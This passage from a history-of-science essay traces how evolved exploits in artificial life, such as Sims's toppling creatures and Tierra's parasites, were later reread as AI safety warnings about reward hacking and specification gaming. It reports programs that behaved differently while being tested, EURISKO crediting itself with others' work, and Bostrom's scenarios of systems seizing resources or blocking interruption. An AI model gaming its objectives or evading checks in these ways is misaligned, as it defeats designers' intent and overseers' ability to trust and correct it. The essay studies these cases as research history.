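Harvey, one of the researchers Risan described, wrote a foreword to Risan's book. He joked that the researchers had agreed to the study on the understanding that they would eat Risan if he did not respect their culture. He found the result "extremely fair and insightful" and wrote that it all rang true. His endorsement is valuable, although the researchers and Risan already had a good deal in common. Risan regarded his informants as colleagues, and one of them had given him a chapter to read on the philosophy he was using to interpret them. Risan also acknowledged that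 he had picked "a tiny handful of stories" from an enormous number of events, so we can't determine from his book how often the group laughed at an evolved mistake or worried about one.

### Ray's objection to Helmreich

Helmreich was mainly interested in what researchers unknowingly put into their artificial worlds. According to Times Higher Education's review, *Scientists who need to get ALife*, he argued that the researchers' ideas about gender, kinship, race, economics and much else shaped the life-forms they thought possible. Publishers Weekly's review of *Silicon Second Nature* focuses more on their claims about their programs, reporting that many of them believed the programs were actual life-forms and would behave unpredictably.

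According to Helmreich's summary, which Hayles quotes, his informants used "world" to mean a closed system with simple laws at the bottom and higher-level phenomena that depend on those laws but "cannot be simply derived from them". By that standard, a program whose behaviour is easy to work out from its rules hardly counts as a world. This supports the view that these researchers took surprise as a mark of success, but it doesn't show how they treated a surprise that ruined an experiment.

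Helmreich paid close attention to the researchers' words. When they spoke of the "seed" of a program, for example, he connected the term with old masculine imagery of sperm planted in passive soil. Ray read an early draft and objected strongly. He wrote that Helmreich "never learned the meaning of 'seed' which is in my mind", and thought the book revealed more about Helmreich than about the people in it.

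Ray's objection also applies to inferring attitudes towards exploits from words such as "cheating" or "adaptation". Hayles reports, for instance, that Brooks summed up his approach to building robots as "fast, cheap, and out of control". Brooks meant that a cheap planetary explorer should run under its own local control, without waiting for instructions from an operator who might not be there to see what was happening. The phrase sounds reckless, but Brooks also warned the field in 1991 about controllers evolved in simulation.

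Still, Ray can't settle the matter just by saying what he was thinking, since people don't always notice how their vocabulary influences them. He made the same point when he wrote that "what we see is what we know". The best check is to compare a researcher's words with what he did next. Sims repaired what he called cheating, while Ray reported no repair after the 72-instruction program's "adaptation".

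### Authorship and control

Hayles begins her essay on Sims by describing how she marvelled at his creatures' cleverness and determination. She had also seen audiences cheer the winners and laugh at the clumsy ones. Even people who knew they were watching the output of a program reacted this way. Since a literary scholar and general audiences enjoyed the creatures too, the researchers' laughter is only weak evidence that they had a special taste for the unplanned.

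Hayles then discusses how Sims encouraged "interesting" results and prevented "inelegant" ones. A designer's intentions are normally hidden in the fitness function, but she thinks they become visible when he intervenes to change something. She also thinks the point of such a simulation is that the designer does not always have to be as clever as his creatures, because he is counting on them to produce solutions he has not thought of.

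These points describe a designer who hopes the program will outdo him but can still reject the result, and who learns part of what he wanted by seeing what he gets. This is a good description of how Sims worked, and it assumes he can recognise a bad result. Hayles was interested in how the designer, the program and the audience together give the simulation its meaning, not in what happens when the designer can't tell that something has gone wrong.

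In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, Hayles examined how Tierra became a story. The program's output was a set of bars, and the parasites and cheaters became visible only when somebody read the code and worked out what it did. A promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute, however, showed the programs as solid, ant-like bodies in a landscape with lightning and a death's head for the reaper. Hayles thought names such as "parasite" expressed an intention that was part of the design from the beginning, which is consistent with Ray's hope for an ecology. She did not accuse him of adding the biology afterwards.

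Hayles's most useful argument gives one reason why a young field that had to defend its value would claim that its programs are alive. A critic can dismiss any odd result in a simulation as an artefact of how somebody wrote the program. If the program is itself a form of life, the result becomes a fact about a living thing, and researchers can study it for its own sake.

Researchers who believed that whatever evolves in a digital world is a fact of nature could take an exploit for a discovery, even if they had no particular fondness for surprises. This explanation fits Ray, who had no outside standard to check Tierra's programs against, but not Sims, who never claimed that swimmers driven by integration errors revealed anything about swimming. Not everyone in Santa Fe believed that the programs were alive, either. One researcher there said that life was in the eye of the beholder: "It's not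 the system, it's the observer."

Control also meant keeping programs inside the machine. Levy reports that Ray first planned to run his creatures on an isolated computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Langton and Farmer, two of the field's leading enthusiasts for emergence, suggested using a virtual computer instead, which helped to make Tierra safe before it existed.

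Langton told Slack that humanity had already acquired the power to destroy life and would soon have the power to create it, and that it was hard to say "which places the larger burden on our shoulders". Ray compared his work to playing God, and wanted digital organisms to evolve "with a minimum of human intervention". The worries that Levy and Slack recorded were about escape and the creation of life, which have little to do with a badly chosen score.

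### How the researchers collected their own stories

The best testimony on bad scores comes from Lehman and colleagues. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic put out an open call and chose 32 anecdotes from the 90 submissions. The anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

The organisers found that the stories fell roughly into four categories, which they arranged under 27 headings. Some headings cover more than one anecdote.

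| Category | What evolution produced | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | High scores without the result the researcher wanted | 5 |
| Unintended debugging | Behaviour that exploited an unknown bug | 6 |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | Valid solutions that went beyond what the researcher expected | 8 |
| Convergence with biology | Something surprisingly similar to nature | 8 |

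Lehman and colleagues put the exploits in the first two categories, separate from what they call "legitimate solutions". The emergence test of Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère could not make this distinction. By 2018, at least, the researchers were making it by asking what each experimenter had wanted.

A few cases could have fit another category. One team disabled the gripper on a robot arm so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a box around clumsily. The search found ways of hitting the box that forced the fingers open until they gripped it. The collection lists this under unintended debugging because it undermined the experimenters' intent, but a team trying to build a robot that could keep working after damage would have welcomed it.

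The numbers in the table do not show how common each kind of surprise is, because the organisers were choosing good stories and may well have wanted a reasonable number in each category.

### Delight, frustration and doubt

Lehman and colleagues write warmly about some surprises but not all. They write that evolution "surprises and delights" when it produces a clever solution that nobody had considered or that people had thought impossible. When it exploits a bug or optimises something uninteresting, they write that researchers often see a "frustrating distraction". In their abstract, they complain that surprising results are "often treated as mere obstacles to be overcome", and that people fix the bugs, change the experiments and move on.

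The organisers complained that their colleagues had paid too little attention to exploits, and wanted them to enjoy and study such results more. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field generally welcomed exploits as discoveries. The organisers may have exaggerated the neglect to justify a new paper, but it would have been odd to invent it when they were writing for those same colleagues.

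They also describe the exploitation of bugs as often entertaining and often frustrating. The same bug can be both, since one that wastes a week of computing is annoying at the time and may be very funny in a conference talk a year later. Much of the testimony about laughter concerns the retelling of these stories, so it is weak evidence of how researchers reacted when they found the bugs.

The reactions the collection reports from that moment are mostly doubt and confusion. Ofria was confused when his programs' replication rates began to rise, and Feldt was suspicious of his perfect scores. Babak Hodjat tested a system on a problem in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal, and some evolved solutions had fewer rules than the task seemed to require. His team assumed the scoring had a bug and tested one of these solutions on every possible case. It passed them all, and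 it needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

Other researchers nearly dismissed real findings. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that released a molecule that helped their neighbours. When the researchers made the molecule more of a burden to produce, most populations stopped releasing it, but a few consistently kept releasing it. Frénoy found that in these populations the genes for the molecule overlapped with genes needed for survival, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other. He thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

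Carole Knibbe, who helped develop the same software, told a bioinformatician that her doctoral project had produced "nothing interesting", only a relation between mutation rates and genome size. He replied that part of it was a scoop, because no existing theory predicted the relation for the non-coding part of the genome. Knibbe and the researcher discussed above both mistook a discovery for a fault or a triviality, which is the opposite of the mistake in the hypothesis.

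Kenneth Stanley's pleasure in a surprise changed the direction of research. He was breeding pictures on Picbreeder, a website where users choose the parents by eye. He had started from something like an alien's face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. This gave him the idea for novelty search. The surprise was productive, but it wasn't an exploit, because there was no formula to satisfy.

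### Why the stories were worth telling

Lehman and colleagues wanted to use these anecdotes to persuade biologists and other sceptics who said that digital evolution was "only a simulation" and could not teach them anything. People in the field often told such stories in private arguments and in replies to reviewers, as evidence that evolution in a computer is creative. The organisers thought the stories would be more convincing in print, with the original scientists vouching for them.

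They also argued that surprising results show that good models do not blindly reflect "the desires and biases of their creators". This amounts to a reply to criticism like Helmreich's, although they didn't present it as one. A toppling tower supports the argument as well as a graceful walker does, since Sims obviously had not planned the toppling. A researcher could therefore have a serious reason to value an exploit and still regard it as a failed experiment.

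The reply only partly succeeds, because a model can reflect its maker's assumptions and still produce results the maker did not want. Sims chose to make his creatures compete for a cube, and Hayles pointed out that stories of striving and winning are very familiar in Western culture. Evolution still produced behaviour in that contest that Sims disliked.

The purpose of the collection affects its value as evidence. A paper meant to show that evolution is creative will favour stories in which evolution looks clever. A program that printed the same number every time and scored well for a week would be unlikely to appear in a set of "greatest hits". People who had been badly embarrassed by an exploit, or who found the subject boring, may also have been less willing to answer the call.

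Memory is another problem, because by 2018 Ray was recalling events from 28 years earlier, Sims from about 24 and Feldt from 21. Lehman and colleagues call their collection "fact-checked" and argue that experimenters are well placed to report on their own surprise. They are probably right about whether somebody was surprised, because that is easy to remember. They also warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look more predictable than they were.

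Hindsight can also affect the researchers who tell these stories. A researcher who has since read about AI safety may remember an exploit as more of a warning than it seemed at the time.

In their discussion, Lehman and colleagues claim that the phenomenon is common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". That is too strong, because their own introduction says some of the results had appeared in print. Two examples are Sims's 1994 warning and the 1999 paper by Mansanne and Schoenauer's team. The claim is more reasonable if it means that papers seldom described how often such surprises happened.

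The collection also has no count of how often researchers were delighted, annoyed or worried, or of how many exploits they met for each valid surprise. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying people in the field, and mention recording physiological signals while researchers work, which would be more expensive. A survey would have to ask about recent experiments to avoid relying on old memories, so it would reveal little about the 1990s.

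### The lessons and the passage on AI safety

The main warning Lehman and colleagues draw from the exploits is that researchers should be more sceptical of their own ability to write a good fitness function, and should expect evolution to expose one failure after another. They write that this lesson matters most where safety is critical, and that anyone who applies digital evolution in the real world should supervise it carefully. They also recommend an "adversarial mindset", which means searching an experiment in advance for harmless-looking choices that evolution could exploit. Finally, they advise researchers to look regularly at the simulated behaviour instead of relying on the score.

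They present the problem as a general one. They compare fitness functions to targets in human society, which people corrupt by working directly towards them. This effect is known as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. They also cite the first rule of directed evolution, in which biologists breed molecules for practical purposes: "you get what you select for".

In their passage on AI safety, they connect misspecified fitness functions with the fear that an AI system will produce perverse results by optimising a reward that looks sensible. They list safety researchers' terms for such problems, including reward hacking, negative side effects and alignment, and offer their anecdotes as concrete examples of how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will encourage. They also suggest that digital evolution could help train people who design rewards. They write that experienced researchers develop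 better intuitions about what evolution will do, but still sometimes get comical results from a new simulation.

Ray, Sims, Ofria and Forrest all put their names to this warning, so people who had worked in artificial life since its early years were willing to endorse it in print. But their endorsement is weak evidence of what they believed when the exploits occurred. The passage cites an AI safety literature that already existed in 2018, and most of the paper's more than fifty authors may have contributed only their own anecdotes.

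## How the same cases came to be read as warnings

By 2018, writers on AI safety had for several years been using evolved exploits to support claims about other systems, including some that nobody had built yet. They took cases that researchers had published or had told one another as stories, and added few new facts about them.

### Bostrom's two circuits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two evolved circuits in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He discussed them in response to a proposal to avoid those dangers by building only tools, meaning software that just does what its programmers tell it. Bostrom argued that people often turn to AI because they don't know how to solve a problem themselves, so they write a test for success and let the computer search for something that passes. A powerful search might find an answer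 that passes the test but nobody would want.

The two circuits were Thompson's tone discriminator and the oscillator that turned out to be a radio. The Conversation's *what is superintelligence?* quotes Bostrom's remark that the algorithm had built the radio "MacGyver-like", after a television hero who improvises gadgets from whatever is lying around. Only the radio was an exploit, since Thompson's circuit did what he had asked, but both supported Bostrom's point that even a blind search uses materials in ways engineers overlook.

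*Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, also mixes successes and failures. It lists evolved circuits beside a program that found an unexpected way to win a strategy game. The thread's author worried mainly that people would gradually stop understanding their own technology.

Bird and Layzell, who ran the radio experiment, had drawn a different lesson from it. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, they treated the radio as a model of how new senses arise in nature, where small bones of the mammalian ear evolved from the jaw bones of reptiles. They presented an exploit as a discovery, as the hypothesis about artificial life predicts, but it was a real discovery about sensors, however poorly the circuit worked as an oscillator.

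Bostrom added a claim about more capable systems. He considered the search methods of his time harmless because they were too weak to find a dangerous plan. A stronger search might find one, either as its answer or while working out how to search. For example, a program might plan to acquire more computers first, or to stop people from interrupting it. The evolved circuits show that a search can pass a test in a way nobody foresaw, but nothing in them resembles a plan to acquire resources. Bostrom relied on argument for that part of his claim.

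### A general account of bad objectives

*Examples of AI's behaving badly*, another LessWrong thread, collected cases "to motivate thought" about how AI systems could misbehave. It listed Sims's falling creatures alongside faults in programs unrelated to artificial life. One commenter described a school timetabling program that was supposed to keep students from walking between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user had entered the distances between rooms but forgotten the cafeteria, so the program treated it as zero metres from everywhere. The program therefore routed everyone through the cafeteria and reported a timetable with no walking.

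Commenters also challenged some of the cases. One traced a story about computer-controlled ships inventing superweapons in a video game to an ordinary networking bug. Others doubted the story of a neural network that was trained to spot tanks but learned to recognise the weather instead. The Sims story survived because a commenter supported it with a passage from Hayles. Good warnings evidently spread as easily as good jokes, even when they are false, until somebody checks them.

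*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a general mechanism, which it calls reward hacking. A fictional office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. The paper mentions the evolved radio in half a sentence, as a sign that the problem also occurs with genetic algorithms.

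Someone might say that each bad objective is just one designer's mistake. Amodei and colleagues answer that such mistakes have common causes, which make a good objective hard to write. They apply these causes mostly to learning agents, but several fit the cases from digital evolution:

- Designers often can't measure the goal itself, only some sign of it. Layzell's equipment measured the signal at the circuit's output, and could not register where the signal came from.
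- A measure may follow the goal closely until something optimises it hard, which is Goodhart's law. Among ordinary animals, the ones that cover ground fastest are good at walking or running. Among bodies that Sims's program could build, some of the fastest were tall and fell over.
- The score has to be stored or calculated somewhere, and the system may be able to reach it. One program that GenProg evolved deleted the files holding the correct answers.

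Complexity is another cause on their list, because a larger system has more places where a flaw can occur. Suppose each part of a system independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that awards unearned points. The chance of at least one such flaw is about 10% in a system with 10 parts and about 95% in one with 300.

They also suggest remedies, and the old cases show why some of these are difficult. One is a "trip wire", a loophole that designers deliberately leave open and monitor so that they can stop any system that uses it. Amodei and colleagues warn that a very capable agent might notice the trap. Ofria's experiment in Avida suggests that a system could avoid the trap without noticing it. He removed the programs that failed his test, and some of those that remained behaved differently during the test. If designers use a trip wire to decide which systems to keep, they may end up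 with systems that avoid the wire and use other loopholes.

Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios like Bostrom's superintelligence led to speculation, so they based their case on changes already under way. Learning agents were moving into more complicated environments and acting with more independence. An error by a speech system usually does limited harm, but an error by a system that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone has time to correct it.

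One practical development was to define the designers' purpose separately from the score. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017), a team mostly from the AI company DeepMind, built a set of small test worlds in which the agent receives a reward and a hidden "performance function" records whether it behaved as the designers intended. If the two functions differ, the designers have a specification problem, but if they agree and the agent still behaves badly, the problem is one of robustness. The emergence test of Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère had no clause about purpose. But the method works best in worlds simple enough for the designers to state exactly what they want. Sims had no exact formula for walking that he could have used as his fitness function.

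### Lists, and a warning from inside the field

Krakovna (2018) combined several scattered lists into one, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and invited readers to submit more cases. Its definition covers learning agents that exploit a reward and evolutionary algorithms that exploit a fitness function, and is meant for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. One reader valued the cases as a "proof of concept" when explaining safety problems to others.

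A list like this is good evidence that the same failure occurs across many methods and laboratories. It can't show how common the failure is, because nobody submits a run in which the formula worked. It also makes every case look like a warning, including those the original researchers fixed in an afternoon.

*The many ways AIs behave badly*, a LessWrong post, made similar use of the stories that Lehman and colleagues had collected. It stressed that the stories described what existing agents already did, and were not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. The anecdotes became data in a debate that had previously depended heavily on thought experiments.

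In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Joel Lehman (2019) took the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had described and asked how each could arise in his own field. He used Sims's falling creatures as a typical case of reward hacking, which he distinguished from harmful side effects, such as when a robot reaches its goal but knocks over a vase on the way.

Hardly any of the old stories involve a side effect of that kind because, as Lehman explains, simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics usually contain only what the task requires. A typical one has a wheeled robot, some walls and perhaps a light switch, so there is no vase to break. The old exploits were therefore harmless partly because of how researchers built their simulations, and their harmlessness is weak evidence of what the same kind of search would do in an office with people in it.

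The argument is mainly that the stakes have changed. Lehman gives the example of a formula, evolved to predict who will repay a loan, that could score well on past data by relying on race and then affect real borrowers. He also notes that researchers in evolutionary robotics do not always test a controller outside the situations it evolved in, so nobody knows how badly it might behave elsewhere. He proposes adding deep holes or fragile objects to standard maze experiments, and having people judge behaviour during evolution instead of relying on a fixed formula.

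In its 2020 post, DeepMind called specification gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity". In one of the post's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. If the blocks are equally tall, flipping the red one raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking it would, so both earn the same reward.

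Krakovna and colleagues say this behavior is a "good sign" for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm has found a new way to earn reward, but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. An artificial life researcher who admired a falling tower as proof of evolution's power was taking the algorithm developer's view, which these safety researchers endorse for that purpose.

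They also argue that a correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, since a good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poor one would miss. Suppose an exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, but a random attempt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. A search that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit, so the specification would probably look safe, but a search that makes a million attempts will almost certainly find it.

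Digital evolution gives this claim only mixed support. In many of the old cases, the loophole was easier to find than a solution to the real task, so even a weak search found it. A stronger search might sometimes have helped. For example, some simulated swimmers pushed once and drifted, but good swimmers would have scored higher, and a stronger search might have found them. The argument about capability concerns loopholes that are hard to find and score best of all, and the collections do not separate these from the other cases.

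Krakovna and colleagues meant the post as an accessible introduction for machine learning researchers, with no new concepts. By 2020, reading such cases as warnings was familiar enough in AI safety to be introductory material.

### What frightened artificial life researchers in 1990

Some people in artificial life had warned of disaster long before this. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), Belin and Farmer predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control, they could pass improvements directly to the next generation and would evolve extremely fast.

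They thought the effect on humanity and the living world could exceed that of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, and they wanted people to act immediately. In the version of the abstract that accompanies a 1991 volume Langton co-edited, they wrote that artificial organisms could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity".

Doyne Farmer organised the field's conference in February 1990, where he suggested that we might be the first species to create its own successors, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The newspaper also quoted Hans Moravec as saying that a "genetic takeover" was under way. Attendees discussed computer viruses as an early, primitive form of artificial life.

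This counts against the idea that enthusiasm for unplanned behaviour made the field's leaders blind to danger. But Belin and Farmer worried about organisms that would reproduce and evolve out of human control, much as Ray worried about programs escaping from Tierra. Such organisms need no objective from anyone, whereas an exploit arises because somebody set an objective, or at least a restriction, and got it slightly wrong. A person could take the danger of uncontrolled organisms very seriously and still see a falling tower as a minor nuisance.

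### The same kinds of fault outside artificial life

In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already warned that if we use a machine we cannot stop in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. He imagined a machine that plans a war according to the rules of a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

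That describes an exploit without using the word, 34 years before Sims published his falling creatures. Wiener identified the general problem and explained what was at stake, but he supported his argument with an imagined case and old tales about wishes that go wrong. Sims reported real exploits and made a general remark about simulator bugs, without discussing the stakes. The safety writers of the 2010s combined Wiener's warning with real exploits like those Sims had reported.

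Researchers in other parts of AI also found real exploits. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which he described in 1983, searched for useful concepts and for rules of thumb that would help it find more. It recorded the value of each one as a number in a slot called "Worth", and it also recorded which rule had created each concept. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* reproduces an account in which Lenat noticed that the Worth of one new rule kept rising. The rule looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful itself.

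A commenter in the thread adds that Lenat sometimes left EURISKO running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had created a rule that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong. According to the commenter, Lenat solved this by adding code that the program could not change. The account is second-hand, but in it Lenat responds as Ofria and Sims did, by finding the cause and repairing the system.

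Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered a simpler case in 1998, when they trained a learning agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent whenever it moved closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start.

The agent might earn one point for every metre it moves towards a goal far to the north. If it loses nothing for moving away, each lap of a circle 10 metres across earns it 10 points, all on the northward half. After 100 laps it has 1,000 points, as many as it would get for riding straight to a goal a kilometre away, and it can keep circling for more. If it also loses a point for every metre it retreats, each lap earns 10 − 10 = 0 points.

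The same repair works whenever the extra reward is always the change in some fixed measure, such as closeness to the goal, because the gains and losses then cancel over any route that ends where it began. The DeepMind post calls such rewards "potential-based" and notes that other kinds can change which behaviour is best. Reinforcement learning thus got a general rule for this kind of exploit that was more precise than anything Sims or Taylor and Massey offered. But the rule only covers how to design rewards, and includes no warning about powerful systems.

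### Why the warning took so long

Taylor and Massey wrote around 2000 that there often seemed to be a way to score highly without doing what the designers had hoped. But it took until the 2010s for evolved exploits to be widely used as evidence that a more capable system might do serious harm.

If artificial life researchers' taste for surprise caused this delay, researchers without that taste should have made the connection sooner. The bicycle experiment is the best available comparison, because Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent that reached a goal, and their method gave them no reason to count surprise as a success. Yet their case appears as a warning in the same thread as Sims's creatures, many years after the experiment. EURISKO is a weaker comparison, since Lenat built it to make discoveries and may have enjoyed unplanned results as much as anyone in artificial life. Still, both cases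 came from outside the field and went through much the same sequence of exploit, repair and later re-reading, which suggests that the main causes of the delay were not peculiar to artificial life.

One plausible cause is that the exploits were contained in simulations. Lehman says that reward hacking in a simulation may waste little more than the researcher's time and effort, and Amodei and colleagues suggest that safety problems got little study because simple agents in simple environments seldom caused them. This explains why few people felt any urgency, but it doesn't fully explain why they failed to think ahead, since Wiener did so with no accident to prompt him.

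It probably also mattered that exploits were easy to fix. Lehman describes the usual sequence, in which an intuitive formula produces something absurd, the researcher patches the formula, and the patch may open another loophole. Once the formula works, the earlier attempts look like the researcher's own mistakes and stay out of the paper. Each laboratory therefore knew about its own exploits and a few good stories from elsewhere, and nobody could tell from the published record how general the problem was. Those who did generalise tended to be researchers whose repairs kept failing, such as Taylor and Massey. Amodei and colleagues accepted that iteration could still fix many faults in the systems of 2016, so they did not claim that earlier researchers had been wrong to patch and move on.

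The absence of a goal explains much less. It fits Tierra, where Ray had set no goal that a parasite could violate, but Sims, Ofria and Krčah all had specific goals. The absence of a goal may help explain why artificial life researchers who studied related problems described them in other terms. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people in the field had studied how predictable open-ended systems are, though the work was "not called 'ALife safety'", and cite examples from 1998 and 2004. Lehman adds that nobody yet knows whether safety research designed for systems with an explicit objective applies to open-ended evolution.

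The remaining explanation is that researchers lacked a shared concept for these cases. The basic idea already existed in economics, which had Goodhart's law and a long history of studying how to pay an agent whose interests differ from the employer's. Lehman mentions a colonial programme in Hanoi that paid for rat tails, which led people to farm rats. But a roboticist with a falling tower had little reason to connect it with rat farms, a bicycle or a war machine. The terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" put such cases into one category, which let people collect them.

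This explanation fits the timing best, because writers began to group cases from artificial life, reinforcement learning and older AI together within a few years of one another. But the people who made the lists were already worried about AI, so their worry may have produced the new category as much as the category produced the worry. Progress in machine learning in the 2010s also made AI failures more consequential at about the same time, and the dates alone are not enough to separate its effect from that of the new category.

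Taste within artificial life could still have had a smaller effect. People who enjoyed a story might have retold it for years without asking what else it implied. To test this, someone would have to count how often artificial life researchers and others drew a general lesson when writing about similar exploits in the same period. The safety lists can't be used for this comparison because they include only cases that someone later found instructive.

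### Whether old simulator bugs say anything about capable agents

A critic can accept this history and still think the warning rests on poor evidence. Sims's creatures had no understanding of walking. Random mutation produced tall bodies, selection kept them, and a change to the starting conditions got rid of them. Other creatures exploited faulty physics, which the real world doesn't have. A capable AI system might also understand that its designers wanted walking rather than falling.

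Some people found the more dramatic scenarios unconvincing too. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* says that the usual examples, such as a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, "just seem kind of silly". The evolved exploits are real, but many are silly as well, and connecting a falling tower to a disaster takes a further argument.

Part of the objection fails even for the old cases. Bostrom mentions an experiment in which biologists bred living flour beetles for small populations by selecting whole groups. The beetles had fewer offspring and took longer to develop, as one might hope, but they also ate one another more often. The experiment had no simulator, so this could not have come from a bug in simulated physics. The biologists selected for small populations, and cannibalism was one way to produce them.

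Krakovna and colleagues answer the point about simulators by arguing that the underlying fault is a wrong assumption, and that a bug is only one way for an assumption to be wrong. Someone who sets up a system to manage traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no security holes. A capable enough system could find one. The parallel is reasonable, but it shows only that a real-world exploit is possible, not that it is likely.

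Language models provide more direct evidence. Sakana AI's false speedups of 2025 came from programs that ran on real graphics processors and got past faulty checks, and in 2026 other developers had to screen out such programs. The models involved had learned from large amounts of human code and text, but their better grasp of what programmers usually want did not prevent the exploits. Developers of real-world AI agents still train and select them with automatic tests, which are software and have bugs too. But Sakana AI's method included evolution, so its case is closer to the old ones than an exploit by a language model working alone would be.

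For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Evans, who directs an AI safety research group in Berkeley, and his co-workers trained language models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. They found that this could lead to misaligned behaviour in other situations. The result has no counterpart in digital evolution, where a creature that Sims bred to fall over did not become more likely to cheat at swimming. If a language model can carry a habit from one task to another, an exploit's harmlessness is a weaker reason to ignore it. The researchers chose the training examples deliberately, so their experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it follows from exploits that a model finds by itself.

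The old cases may make the problem look too easy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, argue that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. It may learn a goal that produces good results in training, then pursue it competently in new situations where the results are bad. Sims could deal with a falling tower by changing how he tested it, but a better scoring formula would not be enough for a system that had learned the wrong goal while scoring well for the right behaviour.
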